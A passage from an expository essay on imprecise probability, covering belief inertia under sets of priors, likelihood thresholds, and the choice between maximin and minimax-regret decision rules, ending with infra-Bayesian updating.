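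They also point out that a larger s, contrary to common belief, need not widen the IDM's bounds on predictions about several draws, though it always widens the bounds on the next draw. Their version of the model therefore allows every total weight up to s, rather than only s. With this change, a larger s never narrows the bounds on any prediction, and the bounds on the next draw are the same as in the IDM.

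The Haldane system shows how little coherence requires. It is vacuous about the first marble, then predicts exactly the observed frequencies, as Haldane's prior does. De Cooman and colleagues show that these predictions are coherent with infinitely many proper priors. Like Cleo's prior, these give probability 1 to all the marbles in the bag having the same colour. They therefore give a mixed sample probability 0, so coherence does not restrict what we predict after seeing one. A person who uses this system is certain that the first two marbles will match, but if they do not, still predicts the observed frequencies.

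Imperfect observation is a problem for all these systems. Representation insensitivity includes symmetry and embedding, so each system starts out vacuous about the next draw, and the latent-variable theorem applies. Learning from the medical test therefore requires giving up either representation insensitivity or the rule of updating by conditioning every prior.

### Brittle inferences from informative priors

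Sets of priors can fail to give useful answers even when their initial bounds are informative. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) consider measurements that can be any number from 0 to 1. The distribution of the measurements is unknown, and we want to know what proportion lies at or above 3/4. Our only prior belief is that the expected mean of the measurements is 3/8, and the set contains every prior that agrees with this.

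Before we see any data, the upper bound on the expected proportion is 1/2. The most extreme prior puts half its weight on the measurements all being 3/4 and half on them all being 0, which gives a mean of 3/8. However many measurements we then observe, the upper bound rises to 1 as their precision increases. This happens because the set includes priors under which almost every distribution with a low proportion has a tiny gap around each observed value. Under those priors, the data are nearly impossible unless the proportion is high.

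We might try to prevent this by requiring every distribution to give the data a reasonable probability. Owhadi and colleagues require that this probability be within a factor of α of what a fixed reference distribution gives. The data can then be at most α² times as probable under one distribution as under another. Since the most extreme prior has odds of 1 to 1, the posterior odds can reach α² to 1, and the upper bound becomes

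α²/(α² + 1).

For α = 1, this is 1/2, the same as before the data. It is 0.8 for α = 2 and about 0.99 for α = 10, whatever the sample size. If we limit the probability of each observation separately to a factor of γ, the odds can reach γ^(2n) to 1 after n observations. With γ = 1.1, the upper bound is 0.87 after ten observations and within 10⁻⁸ of 1 after a hundred.

Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. If all distributions give the data the same probability, the bounds are stable but we learn nothing from the data. If the probabilities can differ, we can learn from the data, but a small change in the prior can also change our conclusions.

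The IDM fails in the medical example because the prior odds have no limit, while the data can favour one hypothesis over another only by a limited factor. The brittleness example has nearly the opposite problem, since the prior odds are limited but some priors in the set make that factor as large as we like.

Someone who commits only to the expected mean has not ruled out priors with gaps around exactly the values that later turn up. This holds despite the natural objection that nobody would choose such a prior. Owhadi and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that the worst prior in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so dismissing a prior for that reason would mean dismissing the whole method. Their answer is too broad, because in the IDM the priors that give the bounds on red are the same for every sample, namely those with means close to 0 or 1.

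Adding more facts of the same kind does not help either. Owhadi and colleagues specify a joint distribution for the first k moments of the unknown distribution (its mean, the mean of its squares, and so on). For any k and any sample size, the bounds on the mean approach 0 and 1 as the measurements become more precise. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), which measures the effect, notes that it does not come from priors escaping to infinity, since the set of distributions on an interval is compact.

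The results require continuous measurements, or a very fine division of them, and a set of priors restricted in only finitely many ways. Inference is robust when there are finitely many outcomes and small errors in a few known parameters. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) illustrates this with a bag of 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is 0.91. Miscounting the fair coins as 99, or overlooking a slight bias in them, barely changes the answer.

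### Credal priors in machine learning

Researchers in machine learning usually choose sets of priors that allow learning and give up near-ignorance. One application is the credal network, a graph of related variables in which credal sets replace single probability distributions. Masegosa and Moral developed models for learning such networks from data. In *Comments on "Imprecise probability models for learning multinomial distributions from data"*, Zaffalon and Corani (2014) treat these models as part of the wider problem of learning from very weak prior beliefs and discuss how the models perform in classification experiments.

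For neural networks, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, start with a finite number of priors on the network's weights and include all their mixtures. They train a Bayesian neural network for each prior and combine the results into a credal set of predictions for each new input. They want to avoid relying on one arbitrary prior and to separate uncertainty that more data could reduce from randomness that will remain.

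Someone still has to choose the priors for this method. The original paper lists no parameters for them, according to *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), which uses ten normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviations from 0.1 to 3.0. These are the values suggested in *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, *probly* uses standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.15.

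The set has only ten priors, so the slowest to learn limits how long the whole set can take. But the set is far from ignorant. On CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, each prior is symmetric between the classes. It therefore gives every class a probability of exactly 1/10 before training, and the lower and upper probabilities are equal. Like the uniform prior for marbles, the set satisfies symmetry and violates embedding. The set represents uncertainty about how strongly the network's output depends on the image, which is where the priors differ.

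Other methods build the credal set from data. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing the set's size. A larger set is more likely to contain the true distribution but guarantees less about the result of a decision. For large samples, one method includes every distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence r of an estimate. The probability that the result falls short of the guarantee then shrinks roughly as e^(−nr) after n observations.

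*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) lists several further methods, including one that keeps only the models whose likelihood is high enough relative to that of the best model. This method compares how well the models fit the data instead of applying generalized Bayes' rule. Someone who applies it to the marbles can start with every value of θ and still learn. After 90 reds in 100 draws, for example, θ = 0.01 drops out because its likelihood is far lower than that of θ = 0.9.

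## The philosophical debate on belief inertia

Philosophers call it belief inertia when evidence does not narrow imprecise beliefs. A statistician who runs into it can switch to a smaller set of priors, but many of the philosophers who favour sets of probabilities are not free to do so. They are evidentialists, who hold that a person's beliefs should reflect only the evidence. They adopted sets because a single probability seemed more precise than the evidence supports. By the same reasoning, a person with no evidence should start with a set that excludes no probabilities, and evidence never narrows such a set.

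The philosopher James Joyce is the best-known defender of this position. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder explains its appeal with three urns of a hundred marbles each. You know that the first holds 50 black and 50 white marbles. You know only that the marbles in the second are black or white, and you know nothing about the colours in the third. A probability of 1/2 for black is right for the first urn. Joyce thinks that using any single probability for the other two would amount to acting on evidence you do not have.

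Evidentialists can accept a precise probability even when the chance is unknown. In another of Joyce's examples, someone draws a coin from an urn in which every coin with bias α towards heads has a counterpart with bias 1 − α. The chosen coin could have any bias, but the symmetry gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. The set should contain every distribution that fits the evidence, and here they all give heads that probability.

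### Joyce's coin

Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, and you flip it a thousand times and see 500 heads. Because your set began with every prior on the bias, your bounds on the probability of heads on the next flip are still 0 and 1, even though the flips look like excellent evidence that the coin is nearly fair. Joyce accepts this result. He thinks that someone who knows nothing about the bias also has no settled view about how the flips should change their opinion, and that nobody can learn without such a view.

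Joyce mentions a repair for people who do not share his evidentialism, though he does not endorse it. It requires each prior to give some weight to every interval of biases, so that no prior rules out the truth in advance, and to give heads an initial probability between two fixed limits, such as 0.1 and 0.9.

Vallinder proves that the repair fails. Take any value c between the limits and any record of n heads in N flips. Choose the Dirichlet prior with total weight s and mean

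t = c + (cN − n)/s.

After the data, the prior's prediction (n + s·t)/(N + s) is c. As s grows, t approaches c, so a large enough s puts t between the limits too. The density is positive for every bias strictly between 0 and 1, so the prior meets both restrictions. For example, after 500 heads in 1,000 flips, a prior with s = 6,000 and a mean of 0.85 gives the next flip a 0.8 probability of heads. Every value between 0.1 and 0.9 therefore remains in the set whatever the data, so beliefs can be inert without being vacuous.

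Vallinder suggests that a different restriction would allow learning, in which the prior weight on heads, s·t, must be at least 1/m and at most m times the weight on tails. But this limits only the prior mean. With m = 9, the mean must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the set still contains the stubborn prior with s = 6,000, and his theorem still applies. An upper limit on s does allow learning, as the imprecise Dirichlet model shows.

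### From one coin to almost every belief

Joyce could treat the coin as an unusual case. Vallinder argues that it is typical, from four premises.

1. A rational person's credal set contains all the distributions compatible with their total evidence, and no others.
2. Compatibility is objective, so it does not depend on who is judging.
3. The same rule governs the set that a person starts with, before any evidence. Nobody is ever in that state, but the starting set represents a person's standards for interpreting evidence, and every later set comes from it by conditioning.
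4. Without evidence, very little constrains the starting set. One constraint is the "principal principle", that someone who knows only the chance of an event should adopt it as their probability. Others allow people to infer chances from physical symmetries, or forbid them to give probability 0 to anything possible.

The constraints in premise 4 govern what to believe given a chance or a symmetry, but not how probable that chance or symmetry is. The starting set therefore has bounds of 0 and 1 for every contingent proposition (one that logic alone neither proves nor refutes).

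Vallinder then looks for ways to narrow those bounds. Learning the chance of an event would help, but Joyce's coin shows that such a person cannot learn it from observed frequencies. Inferring the chance from a coin's symmetry requires knowing that the time of day makes no difference, which is part of a physical theory the person is equally ignorant of. Deferring to an expert requires knowing who is an expert. He concludes that a person's bounds on any proposition stay at 0 and 1 unless the evidence entails the proposition or its negation.

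We can also reach this conclusion by a shorter argument. Let P be the proposition and E the evidence. "E and P" is also contingent, so some distribution in the set gives it a probability as close to 1 as we like. Under that distribution, the probability of P given E is at least as high, so the upper probability of P stays at 1. The same argument applied to "E and not P" keeps the lower probability at 0. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids this result because it is not vacuous about combinations such as "red, then blue".

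Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt, and one of Vallinder's own examples gives a reason to doubt it. He knows that a friend loves spicy food and has eaten an extremely hot curry a few times in the past year. A probability of 0.9 that the friend will eat it tonight seems clearly too high, although no known chance or symmetry rules it out. If that judgement is correct, some ways of responding to evidence are irrational for reasons that premise 4 omits. Vallinder replies that Joyce cannot appeal to such reasons, because Joyce himself criticized single-prior Bayesians for going beyond the evidence in this way. This is a good reply to Joyce, but, as Vallinder acknowledges, it does not work against someone who uses sets of probabilities without sharing Joyce's evidentialism.

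### Excluding extreme probabilities

Rinard (2013) argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that bounds of 0 and 1 are never rational for a proposition like "the next marble is green". If one urn contains only green marbles and you know nothing about the colours in another, you should be more confident of drawing green from the first. On the usual reading of credal sets, this requires every distribution to give green a higher probability for the first urn than for the second, so none can give green probability 1 for the second. The same comparison with an urn of 999,999 green marbles and one white marble excludes every value of 0.999999 or more.

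Rinard also describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth are. Someone who starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on "all green" still has those bounds after drawing four billion green marbles, with replacement. If the lower bound starts at 0.00001 instead, six green marbles raise it to 0.91. Excluding extremes works here because the priors differ only in how they divide their weight between two hypotheses. It fails for Joyce's coin because a prior with a moderate mean can be arbitrarily slow to change in response to evidence.

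However, the evidence does not determine where the limits should be. Rinard accepts that any exact endpoints would be arbitrary and proposes treating an interval as an incomplete description. Saying that a person's probability lies between 0.00001 and 0.99999 then rules out the values outside it without implying that every value inside is a candidate. This avoids false precision, but someone who wants to calculate with a set must still choose its members.

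*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, a defence of a rival theory, also objects that moving the limits away from 0 and 1 commits a person, without evidence, to thinking a very long run of heads improbable. This objection is mistaken if the person thinks the flips share an unknown bias. With s = 2 and a prior mean of 0.99, the probability that the first thousand flips are all heads is about 0.88.

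### Bradley's defence

*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) argues that critics have blamed the wrong priors. It distinguishes complete ignorance, in which you have no idea how the propositions are related, from structured ignorance, in which you know, for example, that they describe flips of one coin. Bradley thinks inertia is correct in complete ignorance, because the vacuous set includes "anti-inductive" distributions, which give tails a probability near 1 after a flip lands heads, and you have no basis for learning if you cannot rule these out.

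In structured ignorance, inertia comes from priors with a very large s. Limiting s gives the imprecise Dirichlet model, which can learn. Bradley uses this model to rebut Castro and Hart's claim that initial bounds of 0 and 1 can never narrow. He also responds to Moss's *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (2021), which solves the problem with constraints on the set as a whole. By contrast, each prior can satisfy a limit on s separately.

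Bradley justifies the limit by people's attitudes to epistemic risk, meaning how willing they are to draw conclusions from limited evidence. A person might require the lower probability of heads to reach 1/2 after ten heads in a row. Since that lower probability is 10/(10 + s), s can be at most 10. A more cautious person could choose a higher limit, and Bradley thinks requiring everyone to choose the same one would be too strict.

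This solves the problem of Joyce's coin but does not refute Vallinder's general argument. The belief that the flips share a fixed bias is contingent, and Vallinder asks how someone who starts without any such belief could acquire it from evidence. Bradley answers that we are almost never completely ignorant, and that we can at least make structural assumptions and revise them later. An attitude to risk is not evidence either, so Bradley has given up the strict evidentialism that Vallinder attacks. Vallinder similarly recommends letting people choose, within limits, how far to go beyond their evidence.

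Bradley's class of sets that can learn also depends on observing the coin without error. If you might misread it, even very rarely, the theorem on imperfect observation applies and the bounds return to 0 and 1 for every value of s.

### Weighting the members of the set

Generalized Bayes' rule doesn't account for how well each prior predicted the data. In *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning*, Cattaneo (2014) gives an example with two observers of a coin. One thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair or has a 3/4 chance of landing heads. The other thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair or has a 3/4 chance of landing tails. Their initial probabilities of heads are 0.625 and 0.375.

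After 77 heads in 100 flips, the two observers' probabilities of heads are about 0.75 and 0.5. The gap is as wide as before, although the first observer gave the data a probability 4.3 million times as high. The obvious remedy is to record this difference by attaching a weight to each member of the set. Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed weights for reliability in 1982, and Cattaneo equates them with the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each member.

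The weights could instead be second-order probabilities, each giving the probability that a prior is the right one. But averaging the priors with these weights produces a single prior. If we weight the two observers equally, this prior gives the fair coin probability 1/2 and each loaded coin 1/4. An observer who starts with it learns well, but it is the kind of precise belief that the set was meant to avoid.

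Likelihood weights avoid this because we don't have to average them. Before any data, all the weights are equal, representing no information about which member to trust. As data accumulate, the bounds may stay at 0 and 1 while the weight shifts towards members that predict well. We need a further rule to turn the weights into narrower bounds.

### Discarding members that predicted badly

One possible solution to belief inertia is the relative-likelihood rule from machine learning, which sets its threshold as a fraction of the highest likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this kind of rule as a candidate that still needs working out.

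Suppose a coin lands heads in 8 of 10 flips, and each member of the set is certain of one bias θ. The likelihood is θ^8 × (1 − θ)^2, which peaks at 0.0067 when θ = 0.8. A fair coin's likelihood is 0.00098, 15% of the maximum. With a threshold of 1/10, we keep the fair coin but discard a bias of 0.4, whose likelihood is 4% of the maximum. The table shows the resulting bounds on the next flip. These bounds would be the same if the set contained every prior on θ, whereas generalized Bayes' rule would leave them at 0 and 1 for that set.

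| Threshold | 8 heads in 10 | 80 heads in 100 | 800 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.63 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0.78 to 0.81 |
| 1/10 | 0.47 to 0.97 | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| 1/100 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 0.66 to 0.90 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

The rule also works when observations are imperfect. One example uses the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 and a medical test with a 1% error rate. After one negative result, a threshold of 1/10 discards every prior whose mean for illness is above 0.91, because those priors made the result too improbable. The upper probability that the next person is ill then falls from 1 to 0.64.

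Vallinder considers a cruder version that discards any member that gives the evidence a probability below a fixed threshold. He objects that it can empty the set and that its results can depend on the order of the evidence. In the coin example, a threshold of 0.01 would empty the set, because even the best-fitting bias gives the ten flips a probability of 0.0067.

Comparing members with the best one prevents this, but only if we compare their accumulated likelihoods over all the flips, which are Cattaneo's weights. If we instead applied a threshold of 1/10 to each flip separately, the first head would eliminate biases below 0.1, the first tail would eliminate biases above 0.9, and later flips would eliminate nothing more.

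Vallinder's more basic objection is that discarding members goes beyond the evidence. This is only partly right, because the evidence determines how the members rank and we add only the threshold. But the threshold has a large effect in small samples, as the first column of the table shows.

Cattaneo identifies a different drawback: no argument from coherence supports the rule. It can even lead to a sure loss. Suppose a set has two members, one that fixes a coin's chance of heads at 3/4 and another that fixes it at 1/4. A ticket pays one euro if the second flip matches the first. Both members give a match a probability of 0.625, so a person with this set will sell the ticket for 63 cents. If the first flip is heads, a threshold of 1/2 eliminates the 1/4 member. The remaining member gives a match a probability of 0.75, so the person will buy the ticket back for 74 cents. The same happens after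 tails, so the person loses 11 cents either way. If the set also includes mixtures of the two members, this ticket produces a sure loss only with a threshold above 2/3.

Generalized Bayes' rule prevents the loss because the person would pay at most 25 cents for the ticket after the first flip. The same caution causes inertia in larger sets. Someone who discards members of a set must therefore give up the idea that lower and upper probabilities are always prices at which they would trade.

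### Replacing conditioning or accepting inertia

*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* keeps evidentialism but replaces conditioning with Henry Kyburg's theory, which bases probabilities on known frequencies. Before you draw from an unfamiliar tarot deck, you know only that the card either is or is not a Fool, so the probability that it is a Fool has bounds of 0 and 1. If you learn that 90% of the cards are Fools, Kyburg's rules give priority to this more precise information, and the probability becomes 0.9. You don't have to assume first that the draw is random.

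Kyburg's theory allows you to accept an estimate of a coin's frequency of heads once its confidence level is high enough. For 8 heads in 10 flips, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.97, close to the bounds from a likelihood threshold of 1/10. Someone must choose the confidence level, just as someone must choose the likelihood threshold. The essay also concedes that Kyburg's probabilities are an unattractive guide to ideally rational decisions, because his updating departs from conditioning.

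The remaining response is to accept inertia as a genuine consequence of ignorance, as Joyce does for the coin. Walley took a similar view of vacuous priors but recommended near-vacuous ones for practical problems. Joyce cannot do this as easily, because his evidentialism gives him no grounds for excluding the priors that prevent learning. He must therefore also accept the conclusion of Rinard's example, in which observing four billion green marbles does not make "all green" any more credible than "a tenth green".

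## Worst-case reward, worst-case regret and the updating rule

Belief inertia becomes a practical problem only when someone has to act. When a credal set gives an option a wide range of expected rewards, a person needs a further rule for choosing. The most common is maximin, which selects the policy whose worst-case expected reward is highest. Statisticians who count losses instead of rewards call it minimax. Infra-Bayesianism also uses maximin. However, the rule can stop an agent from collecting any evidence.

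### A safe arm and an unknown arm

Suppose an agent plays a machine with two arms for 10,000 rounds. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with fixed probability θ and 0 otherwise. The agent knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1.

A policy that never pulls the unknown arm earns 5,000 whatever θ is. Any other policy must pull it for the first time before it has any evidence about θ, so it would make that pull even if θ were 0. Each pull would then lose 0.5, and the policy would earn less than 5,000. A maximin agent that considers every θ possible therefore never tries the unknown arm. If θ is 1, the agent could have earned 10,000, so its regret is 5,000.

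Now consider a policy that pulls the unknown arm 464 times and then commits to whichever arm looks better. It can go wrong in two ways:

- The 464 trials cost up to 0.5 each if the unknown arm is worse, or 232 in total.
- The agent may commit to the wrong arm. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. If θ differs from 0.5 by d, the probability of a wrong choice is at most e^(−2·464·d²). A wrong choice costs d in each of the remaining 9,536 rounds. The expected cost is therefore at most 9,536·d·e^(−928d²), which never exceeds about 134.

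Adding the two gives 366, so regret stays under about 375 for every θ. The true maximum regret is lower, 232 at θ = 0, because the two losses peak at different values of θ. The table shows expected total rewards.

| Policy | θ = 0 | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.75 | θ = 1 | Worst reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Always unknown | 0 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
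| Try 464 times, then commit | 4,768 | 4,884 | 7,500 | 10,000 | 4,768 | 232 |

Maximin ranks "always safe" first because 5,000 exceeds 4,768. To protect 232 in the worst case, it gives up 5,000 in the best.

The number 464 is about 10,000^(2/3). With N rounds and N^(2/3) trials, the same reasoning limits total regret to about 0.8·N^(2/3). The average regret per round is at most 0.037 for 10,000 rounds and 0.008 for a million, and it approaches zero as N grows. Judged by its decisions, the exploring agent learns, while the maximin agent's average regret at θ = 1 stays at 0.5 however many rounds there are.

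### Why the two criteria disagree

Let V(π, θ) be the expected reward of policy π, and V\*(θ) the most that someone who knew θ could earn, which here is 10,000 times the larger of 0.5 and θ. Regret is V\*(θ) − V(π, θ). Averaging over a single prior gives

average regret = average of V\*(θ) − average of V(π, θ).

Average regret is the average of V\* minus the average reward. The average of V\* is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest average reward also has the lowest average regret. Under a uniform prior, V\* averages 6,250. The exploring policy averages 6,189 in reward and 61 in regret, while "always safe" averages 5,000 in reward and 1,250 in regret, so the exploring policy is better by 1,189 on both measures.

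Worst cases do not separate like this. V\* is 5,000 at θ = 0 and 10,000 at θ = 1, so subtracting it can change which θ is worst for a policy. The exploring policy does worst at θ = 0 on both measures, but "always safe" earns the same reward at every θ and has its largest regret at θ = 1. Someone with a set of priors therefore has to choose between reward and regret, while a Bayesian with one prior can ignore the difference.

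A maximin agent still chooses the safe arm when the imprecise Dirichlet model replaces the vacuous set, because the exploring policy earns close to 4,768 under the model's priors with means close to 0. The model could learn from the payouts, but the agent never collects that data.

### Savage's criticism and the case against regret

Abraham Wald's decision theory judged statistical procedures by their worst expected loss. In 1951 Leonard Savage objected that this was far too pessimistic and could absurdly lead someone to ignore relevant evidence, no matter how much there was. He proposed minimizing worst-case regret instead. Economists including Charles Manski and Jörg Stoye later applied minimax regret to choosing between treatments.

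Savage's objection to maximin applies even when learning requires no sacrifice. Suppose an established treatment cures half of all patients and a new one has an unknown cure rate θ. A completed trial has given the new treatment to ten patients, and a doctor must now choose a treatment for all later patients. Any rule that adopts the new treatment after some trial result might adopt it when θ is below 1/2, so its worst-case cure rate is below 1/2. Maximin therefore keeps the old treatment even if the new one cured all ten patients. If θ is 1, that choice means 50 fewer cures per 100 patients. If the doctor instead adopts the new treatment after six or more cures, and tosses a coin after exactly five, the average loss relative to the better treatment is at most about 2.7 cures per 100 patients, whatever the value of θ.

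In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) links Wald's theory to a difficulty that also motivates infra-Bayesianism, namely that models can at most approximate reality. The econometrician Trygve Haavelmo struggled in the 1940s to work out what this means for decisions, and he cited Wald with approval.

The best-known problem with minimax regret is that its ranking of two options can depend on a third. Suppose you draw a marble from a bag of red and blue marbles in unknown proportions. Ticket A pays 5 euros whatever the colour, and ticket B pays 9 for red and 2 for blue. The largest regret is 4 for A and 3 for B, so you choose B. Now someone also offers you ticket C, which pays nothing for red and 10 for blue. The largest regrets become 5 for A, 8 for B and 9 for C, so you switch to A. Under maximin, you would choose A both times.

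The new ticket changes how much you could have won on blue. Still, it is odd that your choice between the other two tickets should depend on one you reject. An agent that always faces the same two arms never has this problem, but a designer could change its behaviour by adding an arm it will not use.

Maximin violates a different axiom, independence, which minimax regret satisfies. Suppose one ticket pays a euro on red and another pays a euro on blue. Both have a worst case of 0, so maximin is indifferent. Now suppose a fair coin will decide whether you get the ticket you chose or the blue ticket. Choosing red guarantees an expected 50 cents, while choosing blue still has a worst case of 0, so maximin prefers red. The worst-case regret is 50 cents for either choice, so minimax regret remains indifferent. Under maximin, your choice can therefore depend on what you would receive if the coin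 fell the other way, which will matter again for updating.

Regret also ignores how much an agent starts with. Losing 232 counts the same whether it leaves the agent with 4,768 or nothing, and an agent that needs 5,000 to survive has good reason to prefer the safe arm. The comparison can also be unfair. If one of two unmarked doors locks behind the agent for good, no policy has low regret in both possible cases. Infra-Bayesians soften the comparison by measuring regret against a whole law instead of one fully specified world.

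### When new information upsets the plan

So far the agent has chosen a complete policy at the start. An agent that instead updates its credal set and applies maximin again at each step may contradict its own plan.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, describe a doctor who learns a patient's address before deciding whether the patient has flu or tuberculosis. The doctor knows that disease may vary by neighbourhood, but not how. Suppose that a third of patients have tuberculosis, that every patient lives in either the north or the south of the city, and that a wrong diagnosis incurs a loss of 1. The credal set contains every joint distribution of address and disease in which a third of patients have tuberculosis.

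Before the address is known, the minimax-loss plan is to diagnose flu whatever the address is. Its expected loss is 1/3 under every distribution in the set. No plan can guarantee a lower expected loss, because the set includes a distribution under which address and disease are independent.

Now the doctor learns that the patient lives in the north and conditions every distribution on this. Some distributions put nearly all the tuberculosis in the north and others put nearly none there. The probability of tuberculosis, which was exactly 1/3, now has bounds of 0 and 1. The same happens if the patient lives in the south. Statisticians call this dilation. Minimax then recommends tossing a coin, which has an expected loss of 1/2. The doctor does worse by using the address than by ignoring it, and abandons the original plan whatever the address is.

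The contradiction arises because the worst distribution changes with the observation. For a northern patient, the doctor fears that tuberculosis is concentrated in the north, and for a southern patient, that it is concentrated in the south. These fears cannot both be correct, since only a third of all patients have the disease. The doctor accounted for that limit when making the original plan, but not when considering the worst case for each neighbourhood separately. With a single distribution, a plan's expected loss is a weighted sum of its expected losses in the two neighbourhoods, so the best plan for the whole city is also best in each.

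Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, interpret the two answers as solutions to different games against a bookie. The original plan is optimal if the bookie must choose a distribution from the set before the observation, while conditioning is optimal if the bookie may choose afterwards. The right answer therefore depends on which opponent one needs protection against. Learning a patient's address does not change the pattern of disease in the city, so the first game is the better model for a doctor.

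They also prove that the two answers agree if the set is rectangular and every distribution in it gives each observation a positive probability. A set is rectangular if combining any of its beliefs about the north, any about the south and any about where patients live always gives a distribution in the set. This condition, due to Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, restores consistency, but to make the doctor's set rectangular we would have to add distributions in which everyone has tuberculosis, or nobody does. The doctor would then lose the knowledge that a third of patients have it.

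Ignoring data is also less attractive when judged by regret. In another example, Grünwald and Halpern compare someone who ignores an observation with a Bayesian who has a uniform prior and has seen four earlier cases. The Bayesian's expected loss is about 0.07 higher if the observation is irrelevant and 0.5 lower if it determines the answer. Minimax loss favours ignoring the observation, but the Bayesian has much less regret in this comparison.

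### Updating that respects the plan

In a 1993 paper, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a family of updating rules that keep the original credal set and change how a person compares options. As Pires (2002) explains in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, a person choosing between f and g after event E has happened first specifies an outcome h for the case in which E had not happened. They then use the original set to compare "f if E, otherwise h" with "g if E, otherwise h". Unlike with a single prior, the choice of h can reverse the ranking when there is a set of priors, as the coin did for the red and blue tickets.

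Gilboa and Schmeidler argued for letting h be the best possible prize, which suits a pessimist who is disappointed that E occurred. Pires notes that this amounts to keeping only the priors that gave E the highest probability and conditioning them on E. The rule resembles the likelihood thresholds from the debate on belief inertia, with the threshold set at its maximum.

This version does not always follow the plan. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, test updating rules on a problem adapted from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The credal set gives black a probability of 1/3 and red a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. One ball is drawn, and you learn whether it is yellow. If it is not, you bet on black or red for a prize of 1.

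If yellow pays nothing, planning to bet on black guarantees an expected 1/3, while planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/4. If yellow pays 1 whatever you bet, red guarantees 2/3 and black only 7/12, because red and yellow make up exactly two thirds of the balls, while black and yellow could make up as little as 7/12. The best plan therefore depends on what yellow pays. The table compares the best plan in each case with the bets that follow from different rules after you learn that the ball is not yellow.

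| Rule | Yellow pays nothing | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan made beforehand | Black | Red |
| Generalized Bayes' rule | Black | Black |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler, h = best prize | Red | Red |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler, h = what the plan pays on yellow | Black | Red |

Generalized Bayes' rule gives lower probabilities of 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red, so it favours black in both versions. Keeping only the priors that made "not yellow" most probable gives 4/9 for black and 5/9 for red, so that rule favours red in both. The last rule is consistent with the original plan by construction, because it holds the plan fixed where E did not happen and chooses the bet with the best overall worst case, as the original plan did. Under this rule, the doctor also diagnoses flu in the north instead of tossing a coin. With "flu" as the plan for southern patients, diagnosing flu in the north has a worst-case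 loss of 1/3 over the whole city, compared with 2/3 for tossing a coin there.

Hanany and Klibanoff show that this dependence is unavoidable, because a consistent rule must take account of the plan or of the options that were available. Two people with the same priors and evidence may then act differently because of rewards that neither can now receive. Some theorists, including Pires, reject this. Pires assumes that preferences after E should not depend on what would have happened otherwise, and derives generalized Bayes' rule from a weaker form of consistency. Under this weaker form, if f is worth exactly y to you once E has happened, then "f if E, otherwise y" should also be worth y to you beforehand. This is the preference version of Walley's condition on prices. Generalized Bayes' rule therefore keeps a person's valuations consistent in this limited sense, even though it can overturn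 their plans.

### The infra-Bayesian offset

Infra-Bayesianism builds the consistent rule into the credal set. Each member becomes a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a reward function f at

λ·E_μ(f) + b.

At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. After an observation, the agent conditions μ and makes two changes for each member:

1. It multiplies λ by the probability that μ gave the observation.
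2. It adds to b the reward that μ led the agent to expect from the branches that did not occur, weighted by their probability.

The agent then rescales the whole set so that a reward of 0 always has value 0 and a reward of 1 always has value 1. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel and Kosoy published under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, illustrates the rule with a coin game. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

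Always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The expected rewards for naming the side that came up are 1 and 0.25. The maximin plan is therefore to always say "tails". If the coin then lands heads, each offset is the reward the plan would have earned on tails, multiplied by the 1/2 probability of tails. This gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Both scales are 0.5.

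| After heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads", conditioning only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Say "tails", conditioning only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "heads", with scale and offset | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails", with scale and offset | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

Conditioning alone leaves the agent indifferent, although its plan was clear. The offset restores the preference for "tails".

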